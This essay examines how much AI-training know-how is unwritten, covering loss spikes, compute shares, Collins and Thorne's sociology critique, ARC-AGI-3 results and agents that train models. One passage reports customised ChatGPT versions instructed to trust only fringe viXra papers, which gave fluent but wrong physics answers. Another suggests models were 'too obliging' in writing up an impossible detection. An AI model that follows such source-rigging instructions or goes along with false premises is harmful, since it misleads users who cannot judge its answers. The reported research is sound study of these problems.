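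Written recipes do sometimes work. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher reproduced the main later stages of training on a single machine within weeks, using an open recipe based mainly on SmolLM3's. The researcher presumably already knew a lot, as a competent reader is expected to. Hard-won lessons are also becoming teaching material. Argonne National Laboratory's course slides, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), tell students to draw every batch from a fixed mixture of sources, and show how to build the index for 2 trillion tokens in about two minutes instead of an hour.

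### A sudden jump in the loss

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model offers the best opportunity to sort the knowledge involved in a single problem. Its training loss kept spiking and recovering. Marin asked outsiders, and some said the run was doomed while others thought the curve looked acceptable.

The team first looked at the gradient, which tells the training program how to change the weights. By default the program capped the gradient's size at 1.0, but in this run it was usually only about 0.2, so the cap did very little. The team lowered the cap to 0.2, and the jumps continued. They had also seen in Marin's log that unusually large updates to the weights always came just before a jump, as a published paper had found. So they began to shrink any update whose size u was too large compared with the previous 128 updates:

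u > mean + 2 × standard deviation

Luca Soldaini, a lead author on *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the Allen Institute, then suggested skipping such updates altogether. Marin modelled its version on the one in the institute's released training code. These measures may have softened the jumps but didn't stop them. At 80,000 steps the jumps became unmanageable, and neither rebuilding the program's record of past updates nor using a different training algorithm helped for long.

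The cure was a small change called QK-Norm. A language model decides which earlier tokens to use by comparing two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k. The score for each comparison is

q · k = |q| |k| cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. If both lists double in length, the score quadruples, and a few extreme scores can dominate everything the model does. QK-Norm rescales q and k first, so that their original lengths no longer matter. After the switch the loss was higher for about 10 billion tokens, then recovered, and the jumps disappeared entirely. Marin had known about QK-Norm from the start but left it out, because a smaller model and a trial run of a larger one had both been stable without it.

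| What would have helped Marin | Kind of knowledge | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| The usual cap on the gradient was too high for this run | Unmentioned, because unrecognized | Nowhere until the team measured it |
| Large updates come before jumps | Explicit | A published paper |
| Skipping large updates may help | Unmentioned, because of mismatched salience | Public code, but Marin acted on a personal tip |
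| QK-Norm helps to prevent jumps | Explicit | Published reports |
| This particular model needed QK-Norm | Not yet knowledge | Nobody knew until Marin tried it |
| How Meta trained larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm | Perhaps secret | Possibly Meta's internal records |
| Which curves look dangerous | Perhaps bodily (somatic) | The eyes of experienced people, who disagreed |
| How much instability is acceptable | Collective | The standards of people who train models |

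Most of these entries would fit on one page, and several were already public. Reading a curve at a glance is the best candidate for a bodily skill, but it isn't much like greasing a thread, because a program can be given the same curve as numbers. The outsiders also disagreed, which makes it doubtful that they shared a reliable skill. How much instability to accept depends on the budget, the deadline and what the model is for. A team can write down its present standard, but it will change as other people's models improve.

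In this case, far more of the knowledge was unpublished, unnoticed or overlooked than impossible to write down. But the rows differ in importance, and we know about them only because somebody wrote them down.

The fix is still not fully understood. Marin suspects that the right settings might have kept the model stable without QK-Norm, and is still investigating. Raschka, in *QK-Norm*, points out that the best comparison he could find also changed another part of the model, so it is hard to tell how much QK-Norm contributed. Even so, recipes that combine several such measures seem to work. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models, the largest with 400 billion weights, that finished training without any jumps in loss.

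### Does the cost of exploration measure what is unwritten?

Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went into the final training of released models (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
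|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

A rival who already knew everything these companies had learned could in theory skip much of the other spending, but this does not show that roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the work consists of unpublished knowledge.

But exploration can be expensive even when its result is easy to write down. Marin used months of computing before it learned that its model needed QK-Norm, a finding anyone can now read in a sentence. A researcher's sense of which experiment to try may cost almost nothing and be much harder to pass on. The spending also covers models the companies never released and text they generated for training, neither of which is knowledge in itself.

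SmolLM3 makes the problem clearer. Its main run took 276,480 of the 437,760 processor-hours that Hugging Face counted, or 63 per cent. Trial runs and debugging took the other 37 per cent, and the company published much of what it learned from them. The same spending could have produced no public record at all. (The share for the main run is much higher than in the table partly because Hugging Face started from its own earlier recipe and counted only one project.)

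The estimates are also rough. Excluding one family of video models, the median estimate of MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent, with a plausible range from 6 to 24. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they could learn from the leaders. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so they call the evidence inconclusive.

### Maintainers, newcomers and people who change jobs

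METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a more direct comparison between people who know a system and skilled people who don't. It asked outside contractors to fix problems in one of its own software projects, and compared them with the project's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, according to *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*. If the two groups were otherwise equally able, lack of familiarity accounted for between 80 and 94 per cent of the contractors' time:

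1 − 1/5 = 0.80 and 1 − 1/18 ≈ 0.94

The contractors had to read code that the maintainers had read long before, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much knowledge was unwritten. The comparison also covered only a few problems in one project. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) cites an estimate that new employees take from a few weeks to more than a year to settle in, but that time also includes reading, practice and getting to know colleagues.

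METR's *Research Update* (2025) raised the worry that a description of a software problem may not contain enough context for an outsider to solve it. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) lists this need for background knowledge among the ways real work differs from METR's tests.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written changes to their projects that had already passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed some of the original human solutions, without knowing which changes were AI-written. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written ones, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Some of the rejected changes broke a project's conventions, which may have been unwritten. Others damaged unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, and better tests might have caught those.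 The tests left out much of what the maintainers cared about, but this doesn't show that tests couldn't cover it.

Staff moves between AI laboratories should provide similar evidence. If a method regularly starts working at a company soon after it hires someone who has used it elsewhere, while other companies with the same papers keep failing, personal contact probably matters. No public study seems to make this comparison. High salaries for experienced researchers aren't conclusive evidence, because a company may be paying for general ability or for a former employer's secrets. Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. Denain and Wu mention publications, rumours, training on a rival's output, and learning that something is possible.

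### How could someone measure the share?

A laboratory that had just finished a training run could ask teams of equally experienced outside engineers to repeat it. The teams would have the same computing budget and AI tools, but different access to the original work. The times in this table are invented.

| What the team gets | Weeks to match the original model |
|---|---|
| The published report | 40 |
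| The report and all internal records | 22 |
| The same, plus written answers to its questions | 16 |
| The same, plus time working beside the original staff | 13 |

Full access saves 27 weeks in this example. The internal records account for 18 of them (67 per cent), which is the effect of leaving things unpublished. Written answers save another 6 weeks (22 per cent). People could state the knowledge in those answers once somebody asked, so this saving is the effect of mismatched salience. The remaining 3 weeks (11 per cent) are an upper limit on the benefit of anything the staff could not write down.

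This limit could be much too high, because experts who work beside a team also provide extra labour and encouragement. To control for this, some teams should get help from equally experienced engineers who had never seen the original run. The researchers could also record all exchanges between the staff and the visiting teams, write them up, and give them to a new set of teams. If those teams caught up, the missing knowledge could have been written down but hadn't been. Any gap that remained after several rounds would be the best available estimate of what people can't put into documents.

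Matching the original model would show only that the teams could copy it. To test understanding, the researchers should also ask the teams to predict the effect of a change, find faults planted in the code, and adapt the recipe to a model twice the size.

The full study would cost about $17.5 million in computing. That assumes 20 teams, five for each row of the table, each using as much computing as all of SmolLM3's pretraining, which would cost about $876,000 at the $2 per processor-hour that *Olmo 3* uses. Five teams per row may be too few because teams vary so much. A cheaper version could give each of the 20 teams a half-trained model with a hidden fault and 64 processors for a week, for about $430,000 in total. The faults would have to be new, since anyone who has read Hugging Face's playbook already knows to check the random numbers.

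## Can an AI system learn what people learn by belonging to a group?

The amount of instability Marin could accept in its training run depended partly on what other people who train models regard as normal. This kind of knowledge is collective, and Collins has argued since the days of expert systems that computers lack it because they don't take part in a group's life.

### The argument from socialisation

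Expert systems were easy to criticize because they followed fixed rules, whereas members of a group also know when they may break a rule, and the rules go out of date as the group changes. Part of this criticism does not apply to neural networks, because they find patterns in what people write and developers can retrain them on newer writing. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) reviews the book in which Collins argued that human-like AI was still not close.

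Collins (2024) raises a newer objection in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, about the order in which people learn things and who chooses what they hear. Children learn to speak, and to tell truth from lies, within a family. At school they learn to read and write, and some later learn a specialty from the people who practise it. Families and research groups are small, and both restrict what a newcomer hears. A language model starts with written text, including text by cranks and liars.

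Collins imagines a baby born able to read, with access to the whole internet but no family. He thinks it would never form a stable picture of the world, even though it was conscious. If he is right, making a language model conscious would not be enough to give it such a picture either.

This is partly speculation, as Collins says of his account of how infants learn what truth is. It also assumes that a machine has to learn as people do. Hubert Dreyfus made a similar assumption when he predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster, and computers then won by calculating. Collins replies, correctly, that Dreyfus's mistake still helped people see that the machine didn't play like a human, but the machine didn't need to play like one to win.

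Collins had a similar exchange with an anonymous referee, who called the 2024 article out of date because a newer ChatGPT no longer invented books by him. Collins wanted to know what mechanism had fixed the problem. He also admitted that he had not kept up with the latest technical work, and said that if critics like him turn out to be wrong, everybody will have learned something. His question about the mechanism is a good one for a scientist, but someone who wants to know whether a model can do a group's work needs to find a judgement that members of the group make well and the model makes badly.

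### A paper that ten physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne's main case is such a judgement. It comes from an earlier survey of physicists, which Collins describes in a working paper, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, later published as *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (2014).

In late 2010 a university physicist, whom Collins calls John Clapham, sent him a paper from the journal Progress in Physics. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, splits a laser beam, sends the two halves down long tubes with the air pumped out, and compares them when they return. Clapham argued that this could never work, because a gravitational wave would have an effect only if the light travelled through a material rather than a vacuum. If he was right, an international effort costing a billion dollars could never have succeeded.

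Collins emailed the paper to twelve scientists in the field, and ten replied. One said it was professionally done, with clear figures and a mostly good explanation of the equations, but none of the ten planned to study it further. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of Clapham, and none had heard of the paper.

Collins listed eight reasons for ignoring it. The physicists supplied seven, and he added the one about training. The right-hand column of the table does not come from Collins.

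| Reason for ignoring the paper | What an outsider could look up |
|---|---|
| Training directs physicists to some journals and away from others | Which journals physicists cite |
| Something about the style | Not much |
| Never heard of the journal | The journal's history and its editor's statements |
| Never heard of the author | How often physicists cite him |
| Never came across this paper or others like it by him | The same |
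| He has achieved little in science | His list of publications |
| The journal and the paper keep citing the same few people | The references |
| It is a typical attack on relativity, long past its "sell-by date" | A century of experiments on relativity |

Collins thinks that looking these things up would not help an outsider much. He had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he didn't know whether a physicist *ought* to have heard of them. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs. It is also hard to set a limit on self-citation, since one respondent pointed out that Collins's own paper contained about as much of it as Clapham's.

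This shows that the judgement depends on knowing what is normal, but a program could learn that from examples without anyone writing it down as a rule. Some of the evidence was also quite easy to find. Clapham's forty most recent papers on the main preprint server were all in a category that physicists take less seriously, and several respondents had looked him or the journal up on the web. The complaint about relativity was partly ordinary physics, because some respondents said other experiments would already have shown the effects he predicted. So the eight reasons seem less tacit than Collins and Thorne suggest.

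The survey also has no comparison paper. Collins sent out only one paper, and all ten physicists ignored it. A program that ignored every paper by an unfamiliar author would have agreed with them, but that rule is a terrible way to judge physics. Members of this group do sometimes make exceptions. Joseph Weber, who founded the field with claims of detection that other physicists eventually rejected, later made odd claims about the sensitivity of his detectors, and some scientists considered those seriously before rejecting them too. Collins and Thorne say that language models can't judge such cases as insiders do, but they don't report showing Clapham's paper to one.

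### Goats after the apocalypse

The tests they do report used puzzles and simple questions. In the Monty Hall problem, one of three boxes, A, B and C, contains a car and the others contain goats. A game show contestant picks A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should accept, because A still has only its original one-in-three chance of containing the car.

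In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see what was behind each door. About a year later, ChatGPT answered this version correctly. It also answered correctly when Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way in.

Collins and Thorne therefore invented a variant that nobody had written about. In late April 2025 they told 20 language models that the few survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 answered yes. A few of the answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none included the possibility that a survivor might prefer the goat to the car.

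| Choice | Chance of the car | Chance of a goat |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Switch to B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Take C, if the host allows it | 0 | 1 |

They also asked people, and got 14 replies. They left out two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the solution to the original puzzle. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car, though some still got the odds wrong. One sensibly wanted C.

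The difference is striking, even with so few people, but the people and the models took slightly different tests. The researchers explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people just before asking about the apocalypse, which made it fairly obvious that the apocalypse was supposed to matter. The prompt they report for the models had no such introduction. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same introduction and include some variants in which the added detail is irrelevant.

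Collins and Thorne also discuss "overshadowing", in which a text is so common that a model misses a change to it. Nikhil Anand, a writer on AI, told GPT-4o that somebody had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive the next day. It answered 50 per cent, as if this were Schrödinger's cat, which starts out alive. *More problems of large language models* (2026), which builds on Collins's 2024 article, sorts failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where models get their information.

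### Do the models get better, or does the writing?

Collins and Thorne think ChatGPT stopped failing on Fraser's glass-door puzzle either because people discussed it online and the discussion entered the training data, or because somebody at OpenAI corrected the answer by hand. They predict that models will soon handle the apocalypse example too, because their own article will be in the data.

Collins and Thorne make a weaker and a stronger version of this claim. In places they say only that some improvements come about this way, and accept that better designs and training methods also help. Elsewhere they say that models seem to get cleverer only because humans do. The weaker claim is very likely true. The prediction about the apocalypse can't support the stronger one, because a model that had become better at reasoning would also start to notice the goats. The defecating goats already seem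 to count against the stronger claim, since presumably nobody had written about them. Collins and Thorne say it remains a puzzle how ChatGPT managed this.

A better test would use problems whose solutions nobody has published. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents such a test, made up of small games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. They keep 110 of the games private. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers used only games that at least two of them finished.

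If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores

S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

A model that takes twice as many actions as people do gets 25 per cent for the level. Testers stop a model after about five times as many actions as people take, when finishing the level would earn it only 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. A model that finished just the first two of five levels in every game, taking about five times as many actions as people, would therefore score 0.8 per cent. In March 2026 the best models scored less than that.

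| When (2026) | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| After July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The next figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September figure from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figure, which is for the standard setup, comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A model that was equally efficient on every level would score 79 per cent if it took about an eighth more actions than the human baseline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 per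 cent with a special setup.

Changes in what people write can't explain most of this. Nobody outside ARC Prize has published solutions to the private games, and people did not learn to write much better about unfamiliar grids between March and November. The ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning. The model had turned some of the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which no model had done in these tests before. AI systems have also proved theorems that no human had proved.

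Part of the rise, though, is due to the setup around the models. In September the standard setup let a model carry forward whatever notes it chose to keep, whereas in March each reply passed to the next turn. Such software can make a large difference. On the easier public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 13 per cent without help. Zeng and colleagues raised this to 95 per cent, without changing the model's weights, by using software that has the model write down a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. People designed that procedure, so Collins and Thorne could fairly give humans some of the credit, but its designers did not supply the rules of each game.

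Developers may also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. A Gemini model used those tests' own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had mentioned it. This is partly why the private games in the new test differ from the public ones. Practice on similar games might still help, but it would be practice at working out rules. Collins and Thorne say models don't improve at something close to that, so the strong version of their claim is wrong.

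### What a game can't test

The foundation deliberately removed cultural conventions from its games, so a high score doesn't show whether a model has learned any. A game's designer decides what counts as winning, and the level ends when the player achieves it. A physicist who ignores Clapham gets no comparable confirmation that this was right. The group's view of what is worth reading also changes. One theorist in the survey was willing to read attacks on relativity until the mid-1990s, decades after most colleagues had stopped.

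Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tested for something closer to insider knowledge. They told several models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked them to write this up for a physics journal. Only one or two flagged that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None flagged that LIGO couldn't have detected such a pair because the frequency of its gravitational waves would be too low.

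This sounds like the sort of thing one learns by working with the detector, but a textbook would do. Just before two such objects merge, the frequency of their waves in hertz is roughly

f ≈ 4,400/M

where M is their total mass in Suns. Here M is 1,010, so f is about 4 hertz, and LIGO detects very little below 10. The researchers also asked for a write-up of the finding and not for an opinion of it, so the models may have been too obliging rather than ignorant. People who work for an enthusiastic boss sometimes have the same trouble.

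Researchers could test for collective knowledge by collecting a few hundred new papers before anyone has commented on them in writing, and asking several members of a field separately which ones are worth an afternoon's reading. They would then check whether a model agrees with the members as often as the members agree with one another. They would measure agreement on the chosen papers separately, because physicists, for example, ignore most new papers, and agreement about those would inflate the overall score. A year later they would repeat the test without briefing the model on what had changed in the field. If the model still agreed with the members as often as they agreed with one another, that would be strong evidence against Collins's view.

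### Letting a model into the group

Collins and Thorne think models lack this kind of judgement largely because insiders form it in conversations that models don't take part in. But some LIGO scientists have begun to give a model access to records of their work. *MARVEL* (Mukund, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for people who work on the detectors. It searches ten years of preprints that mention LIGO, doctoral theses, about 14,000 LIGO documents and years of electronic logbooks, in which staff record what they did and what went wrong. Past records are useful because faults tend to come back after months or years, and a solution from one site often helps at another.

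The assistant looks for passages that match a question in wording or meaning, and a smaller model removes the irrelevant ones before the main model writes an answer with references. It breaks harder questions into smaller ones and puts more effort into those that are going well. The researchers compared this deeper search with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024. A model scored both systems' answers from 0 to 1, without labels showing which system wrote each.

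| Questions from | Assistant | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Research literature (168 questions) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Detector logbooks (135 questions) | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Access to the logbooks clearly helped the assistant answer questions about them, but those questions were about facts. A model wrote each one from a single passage, and the researchers kept only those with a checkable answer, which would exclude a question such as whether a strange noise is worth losing a night's data over. They also used public logbooks, because they couldn't send private records to a commercial model for comparison. The scores don't measure how good the assistant's judgement is.

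A logbook is much closer to shop talk than a journal article is. Collins and Thorne themselves count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation among people who already know each other. But people seldom record what they all agree to ignore, and AI agents may leave the same gap in their records. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, recommends logging everything. Its instructions to agents are to record their decisions and reasons, but also to "focus exclusively on actions taken". An agent that follows them closely might never mention an idea it dismissed immediately.

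Recordings of meetings would capture more of this. Collins and Thorne concede that, because models can now handle speech, one could join a community such as the gravitational-wave physicists and learn from its conversations, much as Collins did over 45 years. They think the model would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, as Collins did, and that the order in which it encountered things would matter. They suggest raising models in different ways to study socialisation, since nobody could ethically do that to children. Their argument is therefore about how developers train models at present, and it doesn't show that a model could never learn what a group knows.

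### Who decides what it hears?

Collins and Thorne also call this prospect dangerous. Groups of scientists control who joins their conversations, which protects them from many bad ideas. If models learned continually from everybody's speech, Collins and Thorne think nobody could check or correct so much material. A model that learned only from the right people would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to choose them. Collins worries that the choice now lies with the wealthy owners of AI companies, and that people will gradually come to share the values of the models they talk to.

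Collins and colleagues showed that it takes little effort to change what a model treats as authoritative. They gave two customised versions of ChatGPT ten papers each from viXra, a preprint server for work outside the mainstream, and told them to trust those papers and not to compare them with anything else. One version answered questions about gravitational waves and the other about the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject. Two physicists scored every answer from the ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 out of 10, and scored the altered versions' answers at or near zero. The non-physicists on the team couldn't tell the altered answers from the ordinary ones without help.

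The altered models were following instructions, so their answers are not evidence that unaltered models judge fringe science badly. The ordinary ChatGPT judged it rather well, at least on settled questions. But the altered models' answers do support the worry about control, because readers can't tell from a fluent answer whose standards shaped it.

Collins and Thorne have started to watch for such changes. They asked 18 models (by their count, though they list 19) whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no. They plan to keep asking, in case political pressure alters the models or the scientific literature. If the answers change, they will still have to find out whether the models or the literature had been altered.

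## How much of the practice of building AI can AI agents hold?

The assistant for LIGO's staff answers questions about old faults by searching the logbooks, so much of what it can do depends on records outside its weights. An AI agent that trains other models can also keep its know-how in several places. These differ in how easily people can read or copy them and in how useful they remain once developers replace the model.

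### Where can an agent keep what it has learned?

Marin's team learned only after sudden jumps in loss that its 32-billion-weight model needed QK-Norm, the small change that ended them. If an agent's developers had trained it on Marin's published account, the lesson might be in its weights, and the agent might add QK-Norm to a new model without looking anything up. Somebody could also put the lesson in an instruction file or in a *skill*, a folder of instructions and scripts that the agent opens when a task requires it. An agent that had dealt with the jumps itself could leave a memory note for its next session. The run log would contain only measurements, such as the loss at every step, but an agent could compare a worrying new loss curve with the old one. Finally, a programmer could turn QK-Norm on by default in the training software, and then no agent would need to know about it, much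 as biologists no longer need exceptional manual skill to copy DNA.

| Store | How practice gets in | Can people copy and read it? | What happens when developers replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers train the model on writing or records of work, or reward good results | Copying is exact, but reading is very hard | The ability goes with the old weights unless training puts it into the new ones |
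| Instruction and skill files | People or models write them | Both are easy | The files survive, but the new model may make better or worse use of them |
| Memory notes | The agent writes them as it works | Both are easy, though a note may be cryptic or wrong | The notes survive, but may deal with difficulties the new model doesn't have |
| Run logs | Programs record them automatically | Copying is easy, but reading takes time | The logs survive, but the new model has to interpret them again |
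| Software around the model | Programmers or agents turn a lesson into a tool, a check or a default setting | Both are fairly easy, though the reasons may be missing | The software survives, but may suit the old model better |

Developers can move practice between these stores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of training jobs for agents, record how the agents do them, and use the records to train that skill into a model's weights, without anyone having to work out what the successful agents did right. Other systems leave the weights unchanged. DataMaster keeps a shared memory of evidence that agents can reuse, and AutoTrainess sets out planning, training, testing and logging as explicit workflows. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), these workflows incorporate human expertise in training models. Some of what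 looks like an agent's skill may therefore be a person's skill, stored in the software.

### Do written instructions help agents?

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills help agents with 87 tasks from eight fields. They estimated that nearly all the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour. They had 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects a model to files and tools) try every task three times with skills and three times without, and used an automatic test to grade each attempt as a pass or a fail. The skills had to cover a whole class of problems, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. They didn't tell the agents which skills to use.

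The agents passed 33.9 per cent of the time without skills and 50.5 per cent with them. If p₀ is the pass rate without skills and p₁ the rate with them, the share of failures that the skills removed is

g = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

which averaged 25.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, though one gained only 4.1 points and another gained 25.7. With skills, MiniMax M3 passed 53.0 per cent of the time, slightly more than the much stronger GPT-5.5 managed in the same harness without them (51.5 per cent).

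The gain from skills was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues think this is because models learn less about specialized scientific procedures in training. That makes sense, since a written procedure should help most where models have learned least. The pass rate also depended on the harness. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2 per cent of the time in its maker's harness and 53.1 per cent in another.

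The average gain is probably a poor guide to what skills do in general, because the researchers left out tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) also objects that most of the evidence comes from agents with hand-picked skills and no memory of earlier work. In practice an agent has to choose from whatever skills somebody has installed. *SkillBuffBench* sets out a test that varies the skills, the memory, the harness and the model separately, using research tasks in materials science and biology.

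On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agents write their own skills before starting each task.

| Harness and model | Change with skills that people supplied | Change with skills that the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

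The agents sometimes failed to find the files they had written, put effort into writing when they needed it for the task, or followed advice that was confident but wrong. This is not very surprising, because they had not yet tried the task and could write down only what their weights already contained, plus some mistakes.

Despite this result, agents may be able to write up what they learn from experience. Several later methods, including the one in *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), have models revise skills. But the published scores aren't directly comparable, because SkillsBench has changed. The 87 tasks in *Evolve Where It Matters* include only 79 of the 86 that another team used to test an earlier method, and some of those 79 have new instructions or skills.

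Programmers often use something simpler than a skill, a single file in a project's main folder, usually called AGENTS.md. It typically describes how the code is organized, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects that had no such file, and on 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had supplied one. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one measured if the file had no effect.

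| Who wrote the file | Projects | Change in tasks solved | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Popular | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| A model | Less-known | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| The developers | Less-known | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files (p = 0.038). Stronger models did not reliably write better files.

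The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Most of the instruction files also contained an overview of the code, but this didn't help agents reach the relevant files any sooner, presumably because they could find their way around by reading the code.

The evaluation may have left little for the files to add. A model had rewritten each task from the less-known projects as a detailed specification, which probably supplied some of the background an outsider would normally lack. The evaluation also checked only whether the code worked, though maintainers sometimes reject working code from AI agents because it breaks a project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for unusual conventions.

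The rise in cost is less certain. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study in which the files made agents more efficient, but notes that the study didn't control for how agents received them. An agent can get the whole file at the start of each session, or just a hint about where to look things up. The difference matters because a person can read a guide once and remember it, whereas an agent without memory has to reread it every time, which adds to the cost. By the economists' reasoning about codification, a file isn't worth having if reading it costs more than it saves, however many agents use it.

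### What can agents do when they train models?

Reproducing published research is the closest agents come to building a laser from journal articles. CORE-Bench tests this by giving AI systems a paper's code and data and having them rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. But the laser builders had no equivalent of the code and data, which would have made their job much easier.

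*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce known improvements without seeing the finished code. The improvements came from a public contest to train GPT-2, a small language model, as fast as possible. For each of 19 records, an agent got the previous record's program and had to reproduce the next improvement, either without hints or with hints ranging from pseudocode (an outline of a program) to something like a research paper. In June 2025 the best models struggled even with detailed hints. People had already written these improvements down as working code, so the knowledge could be recorded, but the agents couldn't yet turn a description into a working program. Agents have improved a great deal since.

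*PostTrainBench* (2026) leaves more of the work to the agent. The agent gets a base model, which predicts text but isn't yet a useful assistant, and has ten hours on one processor to raise its score on a particular test. In March 2026 the best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the companies' own assistant versions. The companies presumably used far more than ten hours, so the gap doesn't measure a difference in skill. An agent could do better than the company on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got one of Google's small Gemma models to 89 per cent on a test of using software functions, which beat Google's official version.

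*TrainExplorer*, from November 2026, evaluates stronger agents under the same time limit on 28 combinations of a base model and a test. It compares general agents, including ones that run on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with systems designed for this kind of training.

The companies' own figures cover more realistic work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company's agents could do the work of a "research intern", by which it means well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives more mixed figures from OpenAI. The agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running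 finished models.

Judging a loss curve at a glance was the best candidate for a bodily skill in Marin's case. If the checks on training runs involve the same kind of judgment, much of that skill doesn't need a human body.

Ordinary jobs may still contain a lot that agents miss. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own research. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

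### What does it mean that Claude led 26 per cent of the work?

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as part of an effort to show the public how much of AI development is done by AI.

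A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level request and people only supervise, which seems to be what "led" means.

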